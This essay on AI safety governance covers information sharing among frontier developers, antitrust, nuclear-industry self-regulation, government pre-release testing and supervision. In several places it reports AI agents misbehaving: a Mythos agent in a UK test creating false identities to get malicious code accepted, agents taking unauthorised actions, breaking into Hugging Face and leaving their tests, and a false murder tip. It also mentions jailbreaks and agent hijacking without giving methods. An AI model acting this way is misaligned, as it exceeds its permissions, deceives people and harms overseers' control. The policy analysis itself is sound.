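A developer that finds a danger in its model can also warn its competitors, who may use the finding sooner than any government could. A trick that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on another's. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that defeated the safeguards of freely available models. The same strings worked, to varying degrees, on commercial models such as ChatGPT. A developer that hears of such a trick early can block it, but the developer that shares the warning gets nothing in return unless the others share theirs.

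### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about certain dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
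- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they go about it.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The exchange began with members only, which left out xAI, the developer of Grok, and every Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try it with other frontier developers.

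The Frontier Model Forum says its members may use information they receive from each other for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include fixing their own weaknesses, designing tests, detecting attacks and preparing for incidents. If Google DeepMind told Meta about prompts that draw out bomb-making instructions, Meta could use them to create training data that teaches its own model to refuse, but not to make the model better at chemistry.

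This restriction is probably hard to enforce for capabilities of concern. If Anthropic reports that an unreleased model can find software flaws by itself, OpenAI learns roughly how advanced Anthropic's models are, and its managers can't forget this when they plan their own products.

The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it gives few details. The narrow scope probably helps, because engineers can discuss a jailbreak without mentioning prices, customers or release dates.

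The Forum had also tried out early briefings, notifying researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The companies were making this work public anyway, so the trials tested the communication channel more than the companies' willingness to share secrets.

A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could come from either a researcher or an attacker.

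Outsiders can't verify much of this. The update omits how many findings members shared, which companies contributed, how quickly the others acted, and which safeguards improved as a result. One company could be supplying nearly everything. Members could also be sharing the findings least damaging to themselves, much as companies mostly disclosed minor violations to the EPA.

It is also unclear how well the agreement covers incidents like those of 2026. An agent's straying from its test, as in Anthropic's visa case, could count as a flaw in the model's "intended functionality". But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve someone attacking or tricking a model, so a member could reasonably think that the agreement didn't cover such an incident.

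### What public evidence shows about an earlier promise

The Forum's members had already promised to share information. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024.

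The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest. Companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI.

Four of the indicators concerned information sharing. Nine companies earned the point for sharing with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the one for sharing with governments. All 16 belonged to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven could show that their forum shared information about risks, and most of these earned the point through membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

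The study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they share. Companies had not promised to publish how they met their commitments, except the one on public reporting, so a company that regularly warned its competitors in private could have scored zero. A company could also score well without sharing much. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with governments through agreements that let officials test their models, regardless of what the officials learned.

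The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on safety practices. But its members are also among the largest developers, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign. The study's evidence predates the March 2025 agreement, so it can't show whether the agreement increased sharing.

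### When competitors keep sharing

Suppose two developers each find one new jailbreak a month. Learning about the other's jailbreak is worth $5 million to each developer. Sharing a jailbreak costs the developer that found it $2 million in staff time, embarrassment and hints about how its model works. If both share, each gains a net $3 million a month. But a developer saves $2 million by keeping quiet whatever the other does, so if they could exchange findings only once, neither would share.

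Suppose two developers expect to exchange safety findings for about ten months, with no fixed end. A developer that shares throughout gains 30 in total. One that receives findings without sharing its own gains 5 a month until the other notices and stops sharing. Unless that takes more than six months, it gains no more than it would have by sharing.

Sharing therefore lasts only if the members can tell who is holding back. This is hard with safety findings, because a silent developer may have found nothing. Regular meetings between engineers who work on the same problem would help, since these engineers have a good idea of what a competent team should have found.

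A narrow scope helps because developers lose less by revealing each finding. If a developer lost 4 instead of 2 each time, ten months of sharing would bring it a net gain of only 10, and it would do better by listening without sharing if it could go unnoticed for more than two months. If each developer lost more than 5 per finding, they would be better off with no exchange. A developer probably loses little by revealing a jailbreak, but it can lose a lot by revealing news about the abilities of an unreleased model.

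Anonymity also spares a developer embarrassment when its model fails, but it makes a member that contributes nothing harder to notice. A go-between can solve this by recording who contributed and removing the names before passing the findings on. The Forum's staff could do this, although the Forum has publicly promised confidentiality, not anonymity. Because the Forum has only six members, their engineers could often guess the source anyway.

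Commercial rivalry can end the exchange of safety findings when one developer pulls ahead. The leader usually encounters new dangers first, so the others learn more from it than it learns from them. If it loses more by revealing its findings than it gains from theirs, it will leave or stop contributing, and the others will lose their best source. A developer may also gain customers when a competitor's safeguards fail in public, which gives it a reason not to help that competitor.

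But one developer's failure can hurt the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers debated stricter controls on the whole industry. The more an accident at one developer would harm the rest, the more each gains by helping the others prevent one.

### Competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) treats agreements between competitors with suspicion because they can raise prices or keep better products off the market. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is very different from fixing prices, but agreeing on how to respond can create a legal problem. If two developers learn that their new models can both help with a biological weapon, they may want to agree that neither will release its model until they have a fix, and a court could see that as an agreement to restrict supply.

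American companies have had little official guidance on what antitrust law lets competitors share. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this in comments to the agencies. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were working on an update in July 2026.

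An article in Lawfare argues that the mere perception that the authorities might act can deter a cautious company from cooperating. But Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's exchange gives Miller's view some support, since six large competitors have run it since 2025 without an exemption. We can't tell what they would have shared if their lawyers had worried less.

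In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would protect developers who work together in good faith and only to address defined AI security risks. One of its main targets is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. The bill would create an affirmative defence, so a developer sued under antitrust law would escape liability if it proved it had met the conditions. It would cover limited delays and restrictions as well as sharing, according to a summary of PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition.

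Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, which supports the bill, also argues in a statement released by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Removing that excuse is a good reason to pass a narrow protection even if the legal risk is small. If sharing didn't increase afterwards, we would know that antitrust law had not been the main obstacle.

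In the autumn, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect their position against newcomers (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of having already illegally agreed to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

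Congress could protect companies that share jailbreaks with each other without also letting them agree on how fast to build AI, which raises much harder antitrust questions. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a specific plan in advance. An article in ProMarket recommends this for a security coalition of AI companies, so that the coalition doesn't become a front for a cartel.

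### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they realised their mistake in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached them. In March 1979, a valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators also cut back the cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

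The utilities that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees tells its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. Its teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work and can tell when a manager is making excuses. INPO grades each plant but doesn't publish the grades. The chief executives meet privately each year and learn how their plants compare, and Rees found that few of them could bear to stay near the bottom in front of their peers.

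The institute also collects reports of unusual events, works out which ones matter to other plants, and sends out recommendations. Its inspectors later check whether each plant has followed them. The Forum describes no such check for its own exchange, and a member can receive a warning and ignore it.

Utilities also face financial pressure. Their own insurance company considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance.

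Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put heavy pressure on the owner's leadership, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Rees believes INPO is effective partly because the NRC can close a plant, so a utility that ignores INPO knows the NRC may step in.

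Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer during the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can neatly separate the two effects.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts all | Yes, partly through a shared bill set by law | Partly, through public anger and new laws |
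| Little competition for customers | Yes, most utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO | No |
| Every company belongs | Yes | No, the Forum has six members |
| Competitors' staff inspect each other | Yes | No sign of it in the Forum's agreement |
| Insurers reward safety | Yes | Hardly at all |
| A regulator can step in | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | In the EU; less clearly in the US |

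Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. A utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Illinois how to run a reactor, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and engineers. This makes inspections by a competitor's staff hard to imagine. Independent inspectors could carry them out instead, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face break-in, but they know less about running a frontier laboratory.

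*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurers cover the risks of AI agents only unintentionally, under older policies that neither mention nor price them. For the worst disasters, it suggests that frontier developers might need a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a direct reason to warn them and to complain about a careless member.

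Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information, as cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight too, and gave up on it for now when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without that oversight, the authority would also differ from INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which works alongside a federal regulator, the NRC.

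### Exchanges that governments support

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects threat warnings from companies in one industry and passes them on to the others. American banks have had one since 1999. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats among providers of critical infrastructure.

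Trout and colleagues recommend that Congress renew the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for the long term to make an AI-ISAC possible, because companies are unlikely to send it much if they can be sued for sharing. They also want NIST to run a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's incident-reporting system for pilots. Developers, insurers and researchers could all learn from it.

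A second exchange started sooner. In July 2026 the White House announced a group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Advanced models can find large numbers of flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and energy networks rely on, and the group's members are supposed to tell each other about these flaws and avoid duplicating work. The group includes developers of open-source models, although the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them.

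The government's group deals mainly with weaknesses that AI finds in other people's software, while the Forum's agreement covers weaknesses in the AI models themselves. A hospital might learn from the group that its patient database has a security hole, but a small AI developer wouldn't necessarily learn that a new jailbreak works on its model. The group therefore doesn't replace the Forum's exchange or make it easier to check.

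### Reporting duties and private knowledge

The example of the two developers shows why the Forum doesn't want sharing to trigger a duty to report. Each developer lost 2 by revealing a jailbreak and gained 5 by hearing about one. If sharing also led to a report, and the developer lost another 4 through legal fees and bad publicity, its total loss of 6 would exceed its gain of 5, and the developers would stop sharing.

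Under the state laws on frontier AI, a developer that knows its agents have caused a reportable incident must report it whether or not it tells its competitors. Sharing findings changes a developer's position in only two ways. It creates a record of what the developer knew and when, which matters mostly to a developer that meant to report late or not at all. It can also alert a developer to an incident that its own agents caused. If Microsoft warned OpenAI that OpenAI's agents had caused a death, New York's 72-hour reporting period could begin with that warning. It is hard to see why a law should protect OpenAI from having to act on the warning.

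The Forum's concern is stronger for findings that aren't incidents. Members may discuss a jailbreak that nobody has used, or a test result that one engineer finds worrying and another doesn't. If the law made them report everything they discussed, they would discuss less. Officials would lose little by leaving these early exchanges alone. Legislators could specify that taking part in an exchange neither creates nor removes a duty to report. Companies could then talk freely about early warnings but would still have to report incidents they had discussed in private.

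Critics worry that a private exchange can become a way to keep findings from the public. This can happen even when a regulator is involved. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave its reports on plant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the NRC kept them private. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked to see them. The NRC refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court sided with it, ruling that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company volunteers and wouldn't normally publish. INPO's grades for individual plants are still not public.

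The NRC, however, can read INPO's evaluations and act if it finds something alarming. Governments have no comparable access to the findings that companies exchange through the Forum, although the Forum says it is exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Businesses that build products on these models can't see the findings either, nor can smaller developers whose models may have the same weaknesses.

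Publishing every finding immediately would be a mistake, since a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a developer. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company a fixed period to repair it, commonly 90 days, and then publish. The Forum's members could do the same with jailbreaks they have fixed, though a finding about biological weapons might have to stay secret for much longer. They could also publish how many findings of each kind they share in a year and how long the repairs take. This would be a very small burden and would give outsiders some way to judge whether the exchange works.

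## Government testers and supervisors inside AI companies

Officials who test a model don't have to wait for its developer to tell them what it can do. Britain and the United States have government teams that test unreleased models, but only when the developer agrees. Supervisors would have a legal right to see a company's records, and they could act on what they found.

### How voluntary testing works

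Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute says it ran its first pre-release test of a frontier model in early 2024, after companies had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute was getting early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

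Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the AI Security Institute tools that the public can't use and details of how their safeguards operate, to help with its work on safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Without such access, a tester who asks the public version of a model for help with a nerve agent and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because, if the model has the knowledge, anyone who gets past the filter can get it.

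The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of tests. The first is automated: the model answers questions that another model marks, or tries to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. This takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. If the results suggest a new danger, staff spend another week or two devising their own attacks and reading individual answers closely. For the most worrying models, outside experts spend several weeks trying to misuse the model, and the institute may compare people helped by the model with people who have only internet search.

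Testers tell the developer what they find, so it can fix flaws even in a product already on sale. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time and let the attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

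The institute doesn't certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature. Testers may fail to bring out an ability that a determined attacker would find later. The institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and it publishes only selected results, as techUK (2024) explains.

CAISSI, the American centre, does similar work. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit whose partners take part voluntarily. The centre was already working with Anthropic and OpenAI when it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It used to publish some of its findings, including two reports on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

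A developer can legally turn either team away. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but the government hasn't proposed compulsory tests.

Testing can cause incidents too. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the British institute ran 122 tests of hacking ability in which agents had internet access and some of the developers' safeguards were off. eWeek reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of these tests, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos agent created false identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer on a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute had its own logs, so the public learned about these actions without relying on Anthropic or OpenAI. But a government that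 wants developers to contain their agents also needs to contain the agents it runs in tests.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also help officials choose those partners.

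The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may not get the model until later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. On the British institute's timetable, the first two tiers of testing can take up to four weeks, which would nearly fill the 30 days and leave no time for the third. All three tiers would probably fit into 90 days, while 14 days might cover only the automatic tests. American testers may work faster, and tests have probably become more automated since the institute described its tiers. But the most dangerous models need the most testing time, and a fixed window doesn't give them any extra.

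The order's tests are also narrow. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never become a covered model, although CAISI can still test it under a separate agreement.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | New models before release, with non-public tools for some work | New models before release | Models that the NSA's director designates for their hacking ability |
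| Time | Days to several weeks | Agreed with each developer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| What the developer learns | Results and weaknesses found | Results and weaknesses found | Assessments "as appropriate" |
| What the public learns | Selected results | Some reports until mid-2026 | The tests are classified |
| If a developer refuses | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | The order states no penalty |

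The order rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warns that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. Developers had reason to take that risk seriously, because ten days after the order the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

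The benefit to a developer of taking part is less clear. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the framework can work without a clearer bargain. A developer might get useful findings and a good relationship with the NSA. But the developer also gives officials evidence they could use to delay its release, and the order doesn't rule that out.

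### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, after months of incidents involving AI agents, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord asks for. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

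The accord's signatories accept no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law.

Large banks have had similar layers for years, with internal controls, a separate risk team, auditors and a board committee. But government supervisors also oversee banks and can read what the auditors and the committee read. Under the accord, a finding can reach the board without any government official learning of it.

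### The case for supervision

Wills would give supervisors the power to gather information and the power to decide how to respond, and each is much weaker without the other. Officials who can't respond can only observe problems, even if they have full access to the company. If they can punish but see only what the company sends, they will often punish the wrong thing.

Suppose a supervisor sits in on a developer's weekly safety meeting and learns that staff read agents' logs only after someone complains. Nobody has broken a law and no incident has occurred, so officials would not learn of this through a reporting duty. A fixed rule would help only if its drafters had anticipated the problem. The supervisor can ask for a sample of logs, suggest a weekly check, and return in a month to see whether staff are doing it. If the company ignores the advice and the logs show agents leaving their tests,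 the supervisor can delay the next release. Such supervision might well have caught Anthropic's false murder tip in July 2026 instead of late September.

Supervisors who visit several developers can also compare them. Wills expects that at first they would mostly spread good practice from one company to the others. They could see how a company uses its unreleased models and ask it to delay releasing a model with new hacking skills until hospitals and banks had fixed their software.

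*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adapts this idea to federal law. It would cover developers that train a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. A standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would check whether each developer follows its own safety plan and whether the plan meets federal standards. ARI would give examiners less freedom than Wills does, because the standards they apply would be published and binding.

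Discretion has drawbacks, which Wills acknowledges. The first is capture. Supervisors spend their days with a company's staff, depend on them for explanations, and may hope to work there later for much more money. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He interviewed its staff and found that many deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. A more recent example is Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but had been too slow to make it fix them.

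Discretion can also produce arbitrary decisions. A supervisor might delay one company's model and allow a similar one from a company with better political connections, and this would be hard to prove. Even when supervisors are honest, companies are left unsure what will satisfy them. The most drastic power is an emergency order to stop training or withdraw a model. ARI would limit this power by making an order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Courts can't so easily check informal uses of discretion, such as advice that a company follows because it fears what the supervisor might do otherwise.

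The information supervisors hold could also be stolen. In 2016, hackers got into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, read companies' results before publication and traded on them, making at least $4.1 million. An agency with the security plans and test results of every frontier developer would attract more capable thieves. Supervisors can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises and taking no copies, though this makes it harder for them to consult colleagues.

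### Why cooperation needs a credible threat

Supervision works best when a company voluntarily reports problems and officials respond reasonably. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz asked why either side would behave this way. He treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated.

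In an AI version with made-up numbers, a developer can be open about its problems or evade the rules. The agency can be flexible, giving advice and time to fix problems, or it can punish every violation it finds. In each box of the table, the developer's payoff comes first and the agency's second.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency punishes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is open | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
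| Developer evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agency is flexible, the developer gets 5 by evading and 3 by being open. If the agency punishes everything, the developer gets 1 by evading and 0 by being open. The developer therefore evades in either case. The agency likewise does better by punishing. Against an open developer it gets 5 instead of 3, because the developer has handed over all the evidence, and against an evasive one it gets 1 instead of 0. Both sides end up with 1, although each would get 3 if the developer were open and the agency flexible.

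But a developer and its regulator deal with each other for years. Scholz proposed that the agency play tit for tat, which means starting flexible and then copying the company's last move. A developer that evades once gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but in the next round it has to be open while the agency punishes it, so it gets 0 instead of 3. It gains 2 and then loses 3, so it does better by staying open.

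This depends on three conditions, the first of which is that the two sides expect to deal with each other again. If the developer sees only a 50% chance of another round with the same agency, it gains 2 by evading and loses 1.5 on average, so it evades.

Punishment also deters evasion only if officials notice it. If they spot one evasion in three, the developer gains 2 from each evasion and loses an average of 1 to punishment. To keep the developer open, the punishment would have to impose a loss of more than 6, twice what the agency can impose in the table. Officials who rely entirely on voluntary disclosure therefore have trouble keeping that disclosure honest.

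Finally, the agency has to be able and willing to punish. If it isn't, the right-hand column of the table disappears, and the developer chooses 5 over 3. Voluntary testing is rather like this on paper, but developers have let testers in anyway because they get free expert help, they want a good reputation, and many of their staff care about safety. But these reasons give a developer little incentive to show officials a result that would delay its most profitable model.

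The agency also needs a reason not to punish a developer that has been open. Punishing it gains the agency 2 now, but the developer will share less next time. An official who expects to be in the job for years will care about losing that information. Someone who expects to leave in three months may prefer the immediate gain, and a developer that suspects this will withhold information from the start.

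### Escalating sanctions

If an agency's only sanction is to shut a company down, its threat isn't credible. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a pyramid of sanctions instead. Officials start at the bottom with persuasion, which should settle most cases. If a company doesn't respond, they move up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then a criminal penalty, and finally suspend or revoke its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, they move back down.

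Suppose closing a developer would cost it 100, but officials would do so for badly kept logs in only one case in a hundred. The expected cost to the developer is 1. If officials would impose a fine of 10 in half of all cases, the expected cost of the fine is 5. The smaller sanction deters more because officials are more likely to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite still want severe sanctions at the top of the scale, because a company that ignores a fine needs to believe that something worse will follow.

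Robert Baldwin and Julia Black criticise this approach in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). Starting gently and waiting for an answer can be the wrong response when a single failure would be catastrophic. An official who learns that a developer is about to release a model that helps people make a biological weapon shouldn't begin with a friendly letter. Escalating sanctions may also do little when companies break rules because their competitors do or because they are badly organised.

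Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of Australia's competition regulator, found that business leaders who didn't accept that price-fixing was morally wrong saw tough enforcement as unfair and lobbied against the regulator. An agency near the top of the enforcement pyramid needs politicians' support. Frontier developers are rich and central to the government's economic plans, so an AI supervisor might lose that support just when it needed it.

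Ayres and Braithwaite recognized that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. When the same few people meet repeatedly and trust each other, they can solve problems quickly, but they can also start doing each other favours. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a third party, such as a union or a consumer group, access to the same information as the regulator and the right to sue. For AI, this would mean showing outsiders some very sensitive records. A small group with security clearances could probably fill this role, but an official would have to choose its members, so a milder risk of capture would remain.

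### What inspectors' judgement was worth in Gujarat

Much of the argument about supervision depends on whether officials use their discretion well. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the best experiment on this question, which involved factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The state's environmental regulator had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as its rules prescribed, and its officials chose where to go. The researchers worked with the regulator on 960 factories over two years. They randomly selected some factories for extra inspections, enough to reach the prescribed minimum, and left the rest to the officials' usual choices. Because the extra inspections didn't depend on how dirty officials thought a factory was, the researchers could compare them with the inspections officials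 had chosen.

Factories in the first group received more than twice as many inspections and more than twice as many citations for breaking pollution standards. They complied slightly more often, but their average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator did not catch more of the extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit, or impose costly penalties more often.

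The extra visits mostly went to factories that were breaking the rules slightly. Suppose five factories in a hundred are extreme polluters. An inspector who visits twenty at random will find one of them on average, while an inspector who has heard neighbours' complaints and picks the twenty most suspicious might find three or four.

Duflo and colleagues then built a statistical model of how the regulator chose its targets. They estimated that half the factories would get less than one inspection a year and the dirtiest might get ten. Inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The officials who chose them had poor information, partly because private auditors were giving them false readings, as the same team had found in 2013. Better monitoring would have helped them more.

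This is good evidence that a rule to inspect everyone equally can waste inspectors' time, even in a system with serious problems. But the threefold difference comes from the model and depends on its assumptions about how factories respond. The study also mainly concerns discretion over where to inspect. It doesn't show whether officials would be fair in deciding whom to punish, which worries critics of supervision more.

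Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, AI supervisors would have to choose among a company's models, teams and logs rather than among hundreds of companies. A developer with thousands of running agents has far more records than anyone could read. An official who has spent a year inside the company may have a good idea of which ones matter, but a wrong hunch would be harder to correct than in factory inspection. A factory inspector can measure emissions by putting a probe in a chimney, and there is no equally simple way to measure how dangerous a model is.

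### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The best-known failure of cooperative oversight happened in American aviation. The FAA must certify each new type of aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work because it could never employ enough engineers to check everything. Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit of employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 people in this unit.

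The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed conditions and moved the tail's stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, based on readings from a single sensor.

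The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's test pilots knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. At Boeing's request, those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Meanwhile, the FAA increased the number of certification plans it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

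On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency, and the rules did not clearly require them to. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

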